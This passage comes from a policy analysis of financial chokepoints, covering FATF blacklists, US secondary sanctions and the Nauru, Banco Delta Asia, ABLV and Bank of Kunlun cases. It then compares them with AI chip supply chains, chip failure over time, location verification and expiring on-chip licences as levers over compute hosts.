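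The FATF once listed mostly small or poor countries. In October 2024 it decided to prioritize reviews of its own members, high-income countries, and countries with more than $10 billion in financial assets, and to review the least developed countries only if they pose a significant risk. It expected this to halve the number of low-capacity countries listed (FATF, 2024). The United States is on neither of the FATF's lists, although in August 2026 it permanently ended the requirement for US companies to report their real owners to FinCEN (Morrison Foerster, *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly*, 2026). In June 2026, the FATF had published an action plan for Bosnia that called for accurate and up-to-date information on who owns companies there (FATF, 2026).

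### Secondary sanctions

Ordinary US sanctions forbid Americans from dealing with a target. Secondary sanctions threaten foreigners who deal with it, even if the dealings involve no Americans or dollars. For a bank, the usual threat is the loss of its US correspondent accounts, so the bank has to choose between the American market and the target's. Under a 2010 law on Iran, the Treasury can bar or restrict the US accounts of a foreign bank that knowingly carries out significant transactions for certain Iranian banks. The Treasury doesn't have to find that the foreign bank laundered money.

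In July 2012 the Treasury used this law against two banks. Elaf Islamic Bank in Iraq reduced its dealings with the Iranian bank concerned, and the Treasury lifted the sanctions the following May. Bank of Kunlun in China, which did little business with the United States, kept handling payments for Iran. The threat works only on a bank that values its US accounts more than the business it would have to give up. Since December 2023 the United States has made a similar threat to foreign banks that help supply Russia's war industry.

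Other governments can tell their companies not to comply with US sanctions. A 1996 European Union law, extended in 2018 to cover the restored US sanctions on Iran, forbids European companies to obey certain US secondary sanctions. Most large European banks stayed out of Iran anyway. In *Recasting Sanctions and Anti-Money Laundering*, the legal scholar Saravalle argues that analysts should treat US financial measures as regulation of foreign finance, not just as bargaining with hostile governments. Banks change whom they serve as soon as the US government announces a measure, whether or not the hostile government gives in.

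### Nauru gives up its shell banks

Nauru, a Pacific island with some 10,000 inhabitants, licensed shell banks, many of which were registered to one government mailbox. A deputy chairman of Russia's central bank said that in 1998 alone, $70 billion had gone from Russian banks to banks registered in Nauru. Around the end of 1999, Deutsche Bank, the Bank of New York and other large banks stopped handling dollar transfers involving the island, although no law required them to.

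The FATF blacklisted Nauru in June 2000. In December 2001 it called for counter-measures, shortly after section 313 outlawed US accounts for the shell banks. A year later the Treasury named Nauru under section 311, and in April 2003 it proposed to bar US accounts for every bank with a Nauru licence. Nauru started revoking licences in 2003 and abolished its offshore banks by law in 2004. The FATF withdrew its counter-measures in October 2004 and took Nauru off the list in October 2005. The United States dropped its proposal in 2008.

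The American and international measures overlapped, so it is hard to tell which persuaded Nauru. The government sold little except the licences, so by complying it lost the fees but did not have to rebuild a banking system.

### Banco Delta Asia and $25 million

On 15 September 2005 the Treasury named Banco Delta Asia, a small family-owned bank in Macau, under section 311. It accused the bank of helping North Korean agencies and front companies pass counterfeit dollars and launder the proceeds of crime, which the bank denied. Depositors withdrew about a third of their money within days, and the Macau government took over the bank's management and froze about $25 million in North Korean accounts. According to US officials, about two dozen other financial institutions reduced or ended their business with North Korea.

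North Korea refused to continue talks on its nuclear programme until it got the money back, and in October 2006 it tested a nuclear weapon. In March 2007 the Treasury made the ban on Banco Delta Asia final. Days later, as part of a nuclear deal, the United States agreed to let North Korea have the $25 million. But the Bank of China would not handle the transfer, and the US government struggled to find another bank that would. In June the money went through the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and Russia's central bank to a commercial bank in the Russian Far East. North Korea shut down its main reactor the following month.

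Macau returned Banco Delta Asia to its owners later in 2007, and the bank operated without US accounts until FinCEN lifted the ban in 2020. Its survival is evidence against the strong form of Stiglitz's claim that such banks "could not exist", although it had local customers and its government had supported it through the run. An offshore bank like Guardian would have had no local customers and no such government support.

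### ABLV closes in eleven days

ABLV was Latvia's third-largest bank and did much of its business with shell companies from the former Soviet Union. On 13 February 2018 FinCEN proposed to bar it from holding accounts at US banks, alleging that its managers had made money laundering central to its business. Depositors withdrew about €600 million over the following days. On 19 February the Latvian regulator, on instructions from the European Central Bank, stopped ABLV from making payments. By 24 February the European Central Bank had declared it failing or likely to fail, and on 26 February its shareholders voted to liquidate it.

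ABLV said it had gathered more than €1.3 billion in cash to pay its depositors, so it may not have been insolvent. But it had lost its access to dollars and could not get enough money in time to survive the run. Comments on FinCEN's proposal were due in April. Latvia's parliament passed a law that spring forbidding banks to serve the riskiest kinds of shell company, so a proposal against one bank forced the country's whole banking sector to change.

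### Why the cut-offs worked

A foreign bank needs its correspondent's consent for every payment. It can't stockpile dollars, because its dollars are entries in the correspondent's books. A government that acts today therefore affects tomorrow's payments, however long the bank has had its account, so ABLV's depositors were right to withdraw their money quickly.

The correspondent is also liable for what it lets through, even if it only moves a foreign bank's money for a fee. It can be fined, and its regulators can inspect its records to see whether it made the required checks. This pressure may ease somewhat, because US regulators proposed in 2026 to focus more on "significant or systemic" failures and less on isolated or technical ones, according to Morrison Foerster.

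A large correspondent that drops one foreign bank loses only the fees from one customer among hundreds or thousands, and a bank such as MBaer cannot retaliate. But a ban on one of China's biggest banks would also hurt American banks and exporters, and the law requires the Treasury to consider such effects. When FinCEN used section 311 against a Chinese bank in 2017, it chose Bank of Dandong, a small lender on the North Korean border.

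Finally, other banks usually cut off the accused bank before anyone orders them to. Saravalle cites research showing that US banks take even non-binding guidance seriously because they want to stay on good terms with their regulators. Foreign banks similarly want to stay on good terms with their US correspondents. A German bank that kept working with ABLV would have had to explain itself to its correspondent in New York, and could have lost an account worth far more to it than ABLV's business. It therefore made sense for the German bank to drop ABLV early, even if it doubted the accusation.

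## What the bank cut-offs achieved and what they cost

Threatening to cut off banks has led many governments to change their laws, often within a few years. It is much harder to show that less dirty money now moves through their banks. The threats have also made it harder for honest customers to send money abroad, including in countries that had done what the FATF wanted.

### New laws

The FATF's first blacklist lasted from 2000 to October 2006, when the FATF removed Myanmar, the last of the 23 countries and territories it had listed. To leave the list, a government had to pass laws against money laundering and start applying them. By that formal measure, the list succeeded everywhere, though some governments took five years to meet it.

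The financial damage from this first list was apparently small. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an IMF working paper (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), reviews two studies of the period. One covered 38 tax havens and found little systematic effect on bank flows. The other covered 36 Latin American and Caribbean countries, seven of them listed, and found that foreign direct investment fell by 0.3 to 0.4% of GDP. Governments may have been reacting to damage they feared or, like Nauru, to separate American measures.

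The FATF began its present lists in February 2010. According to a talk by the political scientist Julia Morse on her book *The Bankers' Blacklist*, only about 20 countries had a strong law against financing terrorism in 2009, and more than 100 had one six years later. She said that none of the countries the FATF was about to list had such a law in 2009. Almost all of them had one five years after being listed, while a country that was never listed had about a 25% chance of passing one within five years. Germany and Brazil, which were never listed, were slower to pass one than some listed countries.

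Morse explains this with her theory of market enforcement, set out in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019). Banks have to check risky customers more closely, but the rules don't specify which countries are risky, so banks feed the FATF's list into their risk scores. Payments to a listed country then take longer and cost more. Local banks complain to their government and ask it to pass the laws, even though banks seldom lobby for more regulation. In the Philippines, lending from foreign banks hardly changed when the FATF first put the country on the grey list, but dropped sharply when the FATF threatened to move it to a worse category. Companies that handle money sent home by Filipino workers became important advocates of the new law.

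The comparison between listed and unlisted countries doesn't isolate the effect of pressure from banks. The FATF lists countries because their laws are weak and tells them which laws to pass if they want to leave the list, so listed countries had more to change and exact instructions for changing it. But Morse also found that the countries quickest to comply were those where cross-border banking mattered most, a pattern that pressure from banks would produce but instructions alone would not.

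### Laws and practice

According to Nershi (2024), 96% of states comply fully or largely with the FATF's requirement to make money laundering a crime. But Nershi also cites field experiments in which banks often failed to screen customers as the law required, and banks in wealthy countries were among the worst.

The FATF's own reviews show a similar gap. *Complex Proliferation Financing and Sanctions Evasion Schemes* (FATF, 2025) reports how countries rate on the UN sanctions that require them to freeze money meant for weapons of mass destruction. Of 194 countries and territories, 54% had laws that at least largely complied with the standard, but only 16% applied them with high or substantial effectiveness. The second figure was 45% among the FATF's own members and 10% among members of its regional sister bodies. The record on terrorist financing is little better. *Fragmented rules worldwide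 heighten the stakes for financial compliance* (Wealth Professional) reports that nearly 70% of the jurisdictions the FATF has assessed have major or structural deficiencies in prosecuting it.

Even a good rating for effectiveness doesn't show that crime has fallen. Countries that adopt a comprehensive law on terrorist financing have fewer and less deadly attacks afterwards, but Morse calls this a correlation, because a government worried enough to pass the law is probably taking other measures too. The data on money laundering aren't good enough to attempt the same comparison.

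Stiglitz expected offshore banks to comply or close once they risked losing their accounts. Some banks that the US government named individually did. Threats against whole countries have led parliaments to pass laws, which can take only a few weeks, but training supervisors to inspect banks and prosecutors to bring cases takes much longer.

### What a grey-listing costs

Countries on the grey list often have other problems that put off investors, such as weak courts or a falling currency. Global conditions, such as a rise in American interest rates, can also reduce investment in all these countries at once. To isolate the effect of the listing, Kida and Paetzold assembled quarterly data on emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017. After dropping countries with missing data, they had 81, of which the FATF had listed 28. They had 2,842 possible control variables, far too many for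 an ordinary regression.

They used a machine-learning technique called the lasso to choose among them. An ordinary regression picks the coefficients that make its squared errors as small as possible. The lasso instead minimises

average squared error + λ × (sum of the absolute values of the coefficients).

The second term penalizes complexity. If a variable explains too little to offset its penalty, its coefficient becomes zero and it drops out. A larger λ removes more variables. Kida and Paetzold ran the lasso twice, once to find the variables that predict capital inflows and once to find those that predict grey-listing. They then put every variable from either list into an ordinary regression, along with a marker for the quarters around a listing. This makes the regression less likely to omit something that drives both the listing and the fall in investment.

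Capital inflows fall by an estimated 7.6% of quarterly GDP when the FATF grey-lists a country, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4.6 to 10.5%. Direct investment, purchases of shares and bonds, and other flows such as bank loans and trade credit each account for about a third of the fall. Only a quarter of the emerging economies in the study's data had a larger quarterly fall during the 2008 financial crisis.

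The estimate depends on few cases, since only about 0.7% of the observations come from quarters around a listing. When Kida and Paetzold counted one quarter on either side of the announcement instead of three, the estimated fall shrank to 4.8%, and with four quarters it rose to 8.2%. In their simpler analysis, inflows dropped at the listing and then recovered, so the loss may be partly temporary. Some of the missing money probably moved into informal channels.

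Newer estimates are smaller. Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, a working paper of the Inter-American Development Bank, put the fall in inflows at 1.3 to 2.6% of quarterly GDP. They also found a sudden break of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points on the date the listing was published. Their estimates may be smaller partly because they set out to measure only the effect of the formal listing, excluding whatever banks had already done during the FATF's long review. The losses were concentrated in emerging economies and in countries that trade a lot.

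Results for bank flows alone are less consistent. Kida and Paetzold describe an earlier estimate by Morse, based on ten listed countries, that bank inflows fell by 15 to 16%. In a larger sample of 47 listed countries and 88 others, the fall is only 2 or 3% and is not statistically significant. An analysis of SWIFT messages from 2004 to 2014, which Kida and Paetzold also cite, found that listed countries received 7 to 10% fewer payments but did not consistently send fewer. Listing probably costs a typical emerging economy something, but the estimates vary too widely for a finance minister to know how much, so the fear of being listed may do more to change laws than the listing does.

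### Threatening banks over chips for Russia

In December 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14114, which lets the Treasury restrict a foreign bank's US correspondent accounts if the bank helps supply Russia's military industry. The order used access to these accounts to enforce controls on goods, including chips.

After the 2022 invasion, the United States and its allies restricted exports of microelectronics, navigation equipment and precision machine tools to Russia, but Russia kept getting them. Hilgenstock (2025), in *Why Europe Must Develop Extraterritorial Sanctions*, used Russian customs records to trace the most important of these goods in 2023. Chinese producers supplied 59.7%. Another 24.9% came from companies based in the sanctioning countries but had been made elsewhere and never entered those countries, and 14.2% had been made in the sanctioning countries and resold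 through places such as China, the United Arab Emirates and Turkey. An export ban has little direct effect on a Chinese factory selling its own chips, but the factory's bank may have dollar accounts in New York that US authorities can cut off.

Banks reacted before the Treasury had to punish many of them. Cleary Gottlieb's *Impact of Recent US Secondary Sanctions Authority* cites reports of banks in Turkey, China, the United Arab Emirates and Central Asia delaying or refusing Russian payments. In June 2024, Vladimir Chistyukhin of Russia's central bank told a conference that a country so dependent on trade faced "ruin" without normal payments, according to bne IntelliNews' *US “strangulation” sanctions on banks causing rising panic in Russia's CBR*. The same article includes an analysis of customs data in which Russian imports from partners such as Turkey and Kazakhstan fell by a third in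 the first quarter of 2024.

*Russia's weak spot* (2024), from the Polish research centre OSW, covers a longer period and finds smaller effects. Exports to Russia from Turkey, Armenia, Kazakhstan and the European Union fell by about 20% in the first seven months of 2024. China's exports fell by more than 10% in March and April but then recovered, and in August were 10% higher than a year earlier. Shipments from Georgia, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan rose, though from a low level, which suggests that some trade had only been rerouted. Russia's total imports fell by about 8% in the first eight months of the year.

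The large Chinese banks, which had the most to lose, withdrew furthest. Bank of China's Russian branch cut its net assets by about 40% in a few months. Many banks treated any yuan that had passed through the Russian financial system as "tainted", and for a time some refused all payments from Russia. These refusals went well beyond the order, and importers of clothes, cars and Indian steel also had payments returned. Small and medium-sized companies suffered most because large ones could afford lawyers and accountants to find other ways to pay. OSW describes several payment methods that partly filled the gap.

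| Method | How it worked | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Small banks near the Chinese border | They had few links to world finance, so an American threat meant little to them | Too little staff and capacity to handle payments on the scale needed |
| Netting | A platform matched a Russian importer with a Russian exporter that held "clean" yuan in China | Needs an exporter with enough yuan in the right place |
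| Companies abroad | A subsidiary, or a middleman with no formal link to Russia, paid from an account in a third country | From August 2024 banks in the Emirates rejected some payments when the final customer was Russian |
| Cryptocurrency, cash and gold | Value moved without a correspondent bank | Often illegal |
| Barter | Traders exchanged goods for goods | Had not got beyond attempts |

With netting, no money has to cross the border. The importer can pay the exporter in roubles inside Russia, and the exporter can pay the importer's Chinese supplier in yuan inside China.

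These detours made imports slower and more expensive, which added to Russian inflation. It is hard to tell whether they also kept Russia's arms factories supplied. OSW thinks the order may have reduced Chinese sales of sensitive machinery, such as lathes and machining centres. There is no good count for chips, because the detailed customs data that Hilgenstock used are not fully available for years after 2023. GAO's *Russia Sanctions and Export Controls*, a report by the auditors of the US Congress, also found that US agencies had no objectives linked to measurable outcomes with targets.

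The US government had to keep adding names to its sanctions list. According to CSIS's *The Russia Playbook Meets the Cuba Problem*, about 5% of the targets it sanctioned over Russia in 2022 were non-Russian and located outside Russia, but by 2025 the share was about 33%, mostly in China, the United Arab Emirates and Turkey. Large banks stay deterred after one scare, but small trading companies are cheap to replace, so the Treasury has to find each new one.

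### A bank that did without dollars

Bank of Kunlun survived the full penalty, which was the loss of its US accounts in 2012. OFAC had accused it of moving millions of dollars' worth of transactions for Iranian banks that others were dropping. According to *OFAC Iran FAQ 207*, the ban was still in force in December 2020, and the only other bank OFAC had ever punished this way was Elaf Islamic Bank, which had complied within a year.

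Kunlun could manage because of its owner and its customers. China's state oil company, CNPC, controls the bank. The Chinese government had chosen Kunlun to handle billions of dollars in oil payments to Iran, which shielded other Chinese banks from penalties, as Lincoln Daily News' *As U.S. sanctions loom* reported in 2018. The Algemeiner's *Sources* (2018) reports that Kunlun had nearly 30,000 corporate clients, largely state enterprises and oil companies, and did most of its business in yuan and euros. According to NDTV's *Mystery Bank In Beijing Behind China's Silence On The US-Iran Conflict?*, Chinese buyers paid for Iranian oil into yuan accounts at Kunlun. Iran could spend the yuan on Chinese goods, so neither side needed dollars. By 2018 the bank was handling an estimated $1.5 billion of this oil trade a month, according to The Washington Times (2018).

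The US government still had some hold on Kunlun through its owner, CNPC. As President Trump restored sanctions on Iran in 2018, Kunlun stopped taking Iranian payments in euros in August and told clients it would stop taking them in yuan from 1 November. Bourse & Bazaar's *Policy Change at China's Bank of Kunlun* quotes the view that CNPC may have been protecting its own interests in the American market. Russian companies later hoped that Kunlun would take their payments because US banks had already cut it off. But Charter97's *Even Chinese Bank Created To Work With Iran Refuses Russian Money* reported that Kunlun had told clients it would stop processing payments from Russia on 29 March 2024. It is less clear that Kunlun stopped doing business with Iran, since NDTV describes it as a continuing channel for the oil trade.

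European governments tried to build a similar channel and failed. In early 2019 they set up INSTEX to let European and Iranian companies trade without using the American financial system, and they dissolved it in 2023. Hilgenstock notes that European companies could not risk losing access to dollars, even though their governments opposed the US sanctions and had made it illegal to obey them. A company that sells to both Iran and the United States gains little from a safe way to be paid by Iran, because the US government can still punish it for the sale.

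The premise that an offshore bank has no other route is therefore true only of some banks. Guardian, whose American clients wanted to spend dollars, could not have copied Kunlun, which needed government backing, trade that could run in another currency, and customers willing to accept that. In December 2022 the dollar made up 50.9% of the value of transfers in SWIFT messages, the euro 27.3% and the pound 4.3%, according to BIS. A refusal by the United States alone would leave about half of these transfers, by value, open to the excluded bank, while a joint refusal with Britain and the euro countries would leave less than a fifth. The figures omit payments made outside SWIFT, which an excluded bank would want most.

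### Fewer correspondents

Banks also dropped customers whom no government had accused of anything. In this practice, called de-risking, a bank gives up a whole class of customers or countries because checking them costs more than it earns from them.

The main measure comes from SWIFT payment messages. In *On the global retreat of correspondent banks*, Rice, von Peter and Boar counted the banks that had exchanged these messages between each pair of countries. The number fell by 20% after 2011, and "virtually all" countries lost some, according to Central Banking's *BIS research finds 20% drop in active correspondent banks*. By 2020 the fall had reached 25%, according to BIS figures quoted by The Payments Association. Between 2011 and 2017, the number of active correspondents fell by 23% for dollars, compared with 15.5% for all currencies, according to Financial Stability Board figures reported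 in ABA Banking Journal's *Basel* (2018).

These counts include a bank once for each corridor it works in, even if only one message was sent there all year, so they are a better guide to the trend than to how many banks a country can rely on. In 2020 the number of relationships fell by 4% while the volume of cross-border payments rose by 7%, which means that payments were passing through fewer banks rather than drying up. This can matter a great deal on a small island, though it matters little to a company in Frankfurt.

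Morse says that Caribbean banks which once could choose from four or five international banks now have one in each country, and that bank can charge more. In rare cases a whole country has lost its banks, as happened to Vanuatu for a time and to Nauru, which had abolished its offshore banks under pressure in 2004. She attributes the general decline partly to the cost of anti-money-laundering checks on customers and partly to other causes, including the stricter capital rules that banks faced after 2008.

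The best evidence of the harm comes from eastern Europe. *How the Withdrawal of Global Correspondent Banks Hurts Emerging Europe*, by Borchert, de Haas and colleagues, used an unexpected change by the US regulator to separate the effect of losing a correspondent from the effects of a local bank's other problems. *Broken Relationships*, a longer version of the research by Kirschenmann, Borchert and colleagues, followed the exports of individual companies. When a local bank lost its correspondents, its business customers exported significantly less, especially the small and medium-sized ones. They made up only part of the loss by selling more at home, so their revenue and employment fell, and some closed. Competitors with better-connected banks did not make up the difference, since the exports of whole countries fell too. The companies had no part in money laundering and were harmed because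 their bank had become too expensive to check.

Stricter rules can also bring benefits. *No Country for Dirty Money?* (Fracassi, Lee and Roukny, 2025) uses the staggered dates of the FATF's reviews to compare countries before and after they tightened their rules. Trade between pairs of countries fell by 4% on average, and by much less where both had similar rules, while foreign direct investment rose by 8%. Kida and Paetzold found that direct investment falls when the FATF lists a country, but the two findings are compatible because investors may well dislike the listing and like the reforms that follow it.

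### Who bears the burden

Critics say that poor countries bear the burden of a system rich countries designed. Al Jarani, writing in the *Yale Law & Policy Review*, calls the campaign against terrorist financing a failed model that high-income countries have imposed through the FATF on countries with more pressing problems. The poorest can't spare the money to carry it out, but they can't risk the blacklisting that might follow if they refuse. Insight Threat Intelligence's *Greylisted and Red Flags* counted only three places in the global North on the FATF's lists in 2025: Bulgaria, Monaco and the British Virgin Islands.

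The amounts of money involved support the critics. Morse points out that the United States has the world's largest financial system, so even if only 1% of the money passing through it is criminal, that is far more than a small country could launder. The FATF's reviews rate a country's laws and supervision, and a country can score well on both while handling an enormous amount of dirty money.

The FATF's ratings give some support to the other side, since its members did much better than other countries on weapons financing. But the members also wrote the standard, and the field experiments that Nershi cites found the opposite pattern in customer screening. The FATF has listed stronger countries too. *Demystifying the Financial Action Task Force* (Zerden, 2022) notes that the grey list included Turkey and the United Arab Emirates in 2022. Turkey is a member, and the FATF had once threatened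 to suspend it.

Defenders can also say that a listing is conditional, because a government can get off the list by completing its action plan. This is a good answer to the charge of arbitrariness, but a weaker answer to the objection about cost. Lagarda and Verastegui found that countries recovered only 40 to 70% of their lost inflows after leaving the list. They suspect this is because correspondent relationships are expensive to rebuild. According to Morse, companies were similarly reluctant to return to Iran after governments lifted sanctions.

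The defence doesn't cover de-risking. A listed government gets an action plan, but a Caribbean bank whose correspondent leaves because the fees are too small gets no such plan, and it can't win the account back by complying because it may already have been compliant.

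## Chips and servers as a chokepoint

A compute host that has bought its chips can go on using them for years, even if the companies that made them object. This limits the use of chips as a chokepoint, although fewer companies are involved in making an AI chip than in processing a dollar payment.

### From lithography to servers

The first step is lithography, in which a machine uses light to print circuit patterns on silicon. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines for the finest patterns, and its main customer for them is TSMC in Taiwan. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* puts TSMC's share of the world's advanced semiconductors at over 90% as of 2023, counting phone and computer processors as well as AI chips. An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacked memory chips that feed it data quickly. Packaging joins the processor and the memory on a common base.

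| Step | Main suppliers | Country or territory | Concentration | Sells to compute hosts directly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands | One supplier of the most advanced machines | No, to chip factories |
| Chip fabrication | TSMC | Taiwan | Over 90% of advanced chips in 2023 | No, to chip designers |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States | Three firms make nearly all of the most advanced kind | No, to chip designers and packagers |
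| Packaging | TSMC, with some work at ASE and Amkor | Taiwan, United States | TSMC leads | No, to chip designers |
| Chip design | Nvidia, then AMD and the large cloud platforms | United States | Nvidia leads by a wide margin | Partly; most chips arrive in other companies' servers |
| Server assembly | Foxconn, Dell, Supermicro and others | Taiwan, United States | Many competing firms | Yes |

The supply of AI chips is more concentrated than dollar payments ever were. An offshore bank that one US correspondent refused could try many others. A compute provider that Nvidia refuses can try AMD, but TSMC makes the processors for both.

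Governments are in a weaker position over chips than over correspondent banking, because all dollar correspondents come under US law, while the companies in the table answer to several governments. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea are not in the G7, so a G7 refusal to supply a host would need outside help. The United States claims authority over many foreign products made with American technology, but it still seeks its partners' agreement. The MATCH Act, a bill on chipmaking machines, would give partner countries 150 days to align their export controls with American ones (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

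The suppliers with the fewest competitors are also the furthest from the hosts in the supply chain. ASML can refuse to sell to a chip factory, but it does not know which data centres will end up with the factory's chips. TSMC deals with chip designers, and front companies have allegedly deceived it even about which designers it was supplying. Server makers know the hosts, but a host cut off by one can buy from another.

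That leaves Nvidia as the closest equivalent to a correspondent bank, since it is hard to replace and can choose among hosts. It has begun to use this position. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026), citing an article in The Information, reports that a specialist host now gets no chips from Nvidia until it has disclosed who its customers are and how much capacity each of them needs. If the data centre meant for the chips falls behind schedule, Nvidia can take them back. US banks must similarly find out which other banks use an offshore bank's account, but they can keep asking for as long as the account is open, whereas Nvidia's bargaining power is greatest before delivery.

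### Stock and flow

A bank relies on its correspondent for ongoing payments, whereas a host needs its supplier only to obtain chips. Once the servers are running, they can train a model without communicating with Nvidia.

A host that wants to grow does need new chips. The research institute Epoch AI estimates in *Trends in AI* (updated November 2026) that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. If that rate holds, the chips sold in the coming year will have one and a half times as much computing power as all the AI chips sold before them. A host that plans to expand therefore has a lot to lose from a cut-off, even if its existing chips keep working, but the threat is much weaker for a host that is content with the chips it has or expects to close in two years anyway.

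### Ten thousand chips without a supplier

Suppose a host has 10,000 new chips, and every chip and server supplier cuts it off on the same day. It gets no more chips, spare parts or repairs, but keeps its building, power and network connection. Its remaining computing capacity then depends on how many chips fail permanently.

Published failure rates vary widely, partly because they count different things. *Terrestrial GPU Annual Failure Rate*, a set of anonymous research notes, estimates that about 4% of chips fail permanently each year. This roughly fits an anecdote Goedecke found on a web forum about a university cluster that lost less than 20% of its chips in six years. Both sources are weak. According to *ReviveMoE* (2026), IBM reported a much higher hardware failure rate for its own AI systems, 2 to 5% a month. That figure includes many faults that the vendor had to repair, so it gives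 some idea of what happens when the vendor refuses.

The low-loss case below assumes that 4% of the remaining chips fail for good each year. The high-loss case takes the bottom of IBM's range, 2% a month, and assumes that nobody can repair any of them. This is probably too pessimistic, since IBM said only that many of the failures needed the vendor. If *f* is the share of chips lost in a year, the host has

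10,000 × (1 − *f*)ᵗ

chips left after *t* years. The computing that goes into leading training runs has grown fivefold a year since 2020, by Epoch AI's estimate. To see how the host does against the leaders, the number of chips left has to be divided by 5ᵗ.

| Time since the cut-off | Chips left, low loss | Chips left, high loss | Computing power relative to leading training runs (day of the cut-off = 100) | Payments through a bank's closed dollar account |
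|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 10,000 | 100 | None |
| One year | 9,600 | 7,850 | 16 to 19 | None |
| Two years | 9,220 | 6,160 | 2.5 to 3.7 | None |
| Three years | 8,850 | 4,830 | 0.4 to 0.7 | None |

The host loses its standing mainly because everyone else keeps growing. Even if none of its chips failed, its score after three years would be only 0.8. If they failed at 5% a month, the top of IBM's range, it would have about 1,580 left by then, but the failures would still matter less than the leaders' growth.

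Suppose that on the day of the cut-off, the host could have done a tenth of a leading training run in three months. Three years later, in the low-loss case, it would need about 35 years to do a tenth of a leading run at that time.

The comparison somewhat overstates the decline. Leading training runs have grown partly because developers train for longer, which a host with old chips can also do. Better software also gets more out of any chip. The host would keep 3 to 6% of its original position after three years if measured against worldwide chip sales, which grow more slowly than training runs.

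The host would also have started with far less computing power than the largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis. Colossus 2 has the computing power of an estimated 1.5 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that Epoch AI uses as its unit. Even if each of the host's new chips were worth four H100s, the host would have less than 3% of that power. Cutting off the host would make little difference to who trains the largest models.

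Most of the damage to a bank comes in the first days. The shareholders of Latvia's ABLV voted to close the bank within 13 days of the American proposal. Over the same period, the host would lose between 15 and 90 of its 10,000 chips. Its managers would have years to find another supplier, challenge the decision in court or wait for a change of government in Washington.

### What old chips can still do

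Epoch AI has measured how long chips stay in use for training the largest models. It looked at the five designs, from Nvidia's V100 onwards, that developers seemed to have stopped using for models among the ten largest at publication. The median time from a chip's release to the last such model was 3.9 years, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5. But training such a model today takes many more than 10,000 chips, so the host in the example would probably have too few even before its chips became outdated.

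Chips stay useful for longer in other work. In February 2026 the head of Amazon Web Services claimed that the company had never retired a server with A100 chips, which Nvidia introduced in 2020, and Google says it has eight-year-old chips in full use, as Goedecke notes. Gretzinger explains in *The Chip, Not the Code* that running a finished model takes far less computing power than training a leading one and doesn't need tens of thousands of chips wired together in one place. With 8,850 ageing chips, the host could still run models that anyone can download, adapt them to new purposes and train smaller ones. It could also keep renting to customers without recording their names, and the cut-off wouldn't stop it from running a model that lacks a required licence.

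Old chips may become unprofitable before they break. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) points out that newer chips do more computing with the same electricity, so an old one eventually earns less than the cost of powering and cooling it. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power a dollar buys has grown by 49% a year since 2023, or a factor of 3.3 over three years. If rents fell by the same factor, the 8,850 surviving chips would together earn about 27% of what the original 10,000 did.

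Rents may not fall that fast while demand for chips exceeds supply. A rogue host may also have customers whom no other host will accept, and they might pay extra. A cut-off could then drive away its ordinary customers, who can rent newer chips elsewhere, and leave it dependent on the customers that governments worry about most.

### Checking where chips are

Several proposals would make hosts depend on their suppliers' continuing cooperation, as banks depend on their correspondent banks. The most developed is the location check. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 think-tank paper, notes that export officials cannot reliably learn where chips are after they are sold, and favours estimating their location from signal delay.

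Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes how this works. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends a signal to the chip, which sends back cryptographic proof of its identity. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be:

greatest possible distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the answer arrives after 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 kilometres from the server. It is usually much closer, because signals travel about a third slower in fibre-optic cable, and network equipment delays them further. Readings from several servers narrow down its location.

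Location verification could cover the world with good accuracy using fewer than 500 landmark servers, according to research cited in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*. A former Intel firmware engineer says in the same article that the change to the chips would not take Nvidia much work. At best, the method locates a chip to within about 20 miles, according to a Georgetown University estimate reported in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not always Singapore from the Malaysian data centres across the strait.

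Nvidia already has a tool called Fleet Intelligence, which Wccftech reported was optional for customers when it was introduced in 2025. Software on the host's servers sends Nvidia readings such as temperature, power use and errors. It also checks daily that each chip is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its firmware, the low-level software that operates the chip. Nvidia offers this integrity check only on its two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, although Transformer reports that the delay method has been successfully demonstrated on the older H100.

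On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require specialist hosts outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool, which by then covered more than 100,000 chips (Martin 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Voltgrid News noted that Nvidia gave no start date and did not explain what would happen to a host that refused. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a server supplier with customers in Malaysia, told Martin that his company would adopt the tool if promising to do so helped it get approval for chips.

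Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software resembles the certificate that a foreign bank gives its US correspondent, except that chips report every day instead of every three years. But a foreign bank loses its account if it doesn't renew its certificate, while a chip that fails its check keeps running, because the software can only monitor it. Nvidia can refuse the host's next order, so the check mainly deters hosts that expect to order again.

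### Licences that expire

An expiring digital licence inside the chip would go further, because the chip would work only while the licence was valid. This licence is separate from the export licence that a government grants to the seller. It is a short message that names the chip and sets an end date or a maximum amount of computing. The issuer, which could be the designer or a regulator, signs it with a secret cryptographic key. A protected part of the chip verifies the signature, and when the licence runs out, the chip slows down or stops until a new one arrives. Before renewing, the issuer could demand a location check or proof that the host knows its customers.

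The power this gives the issuer depends on how long each licence lasts. If the host with 10,000 chips had 90-day licences with evenly spread end dates, a refusal to renew would stop about 3,300 chips in the first 30 days and all of them within 90. With one-day licences, the host would depend on the issuer nearly as much as a bank depends on its correspondent. But a day-long fault at the issuer would then also stop every honest host's chips, compared with about 1% of them under 90-day licences.

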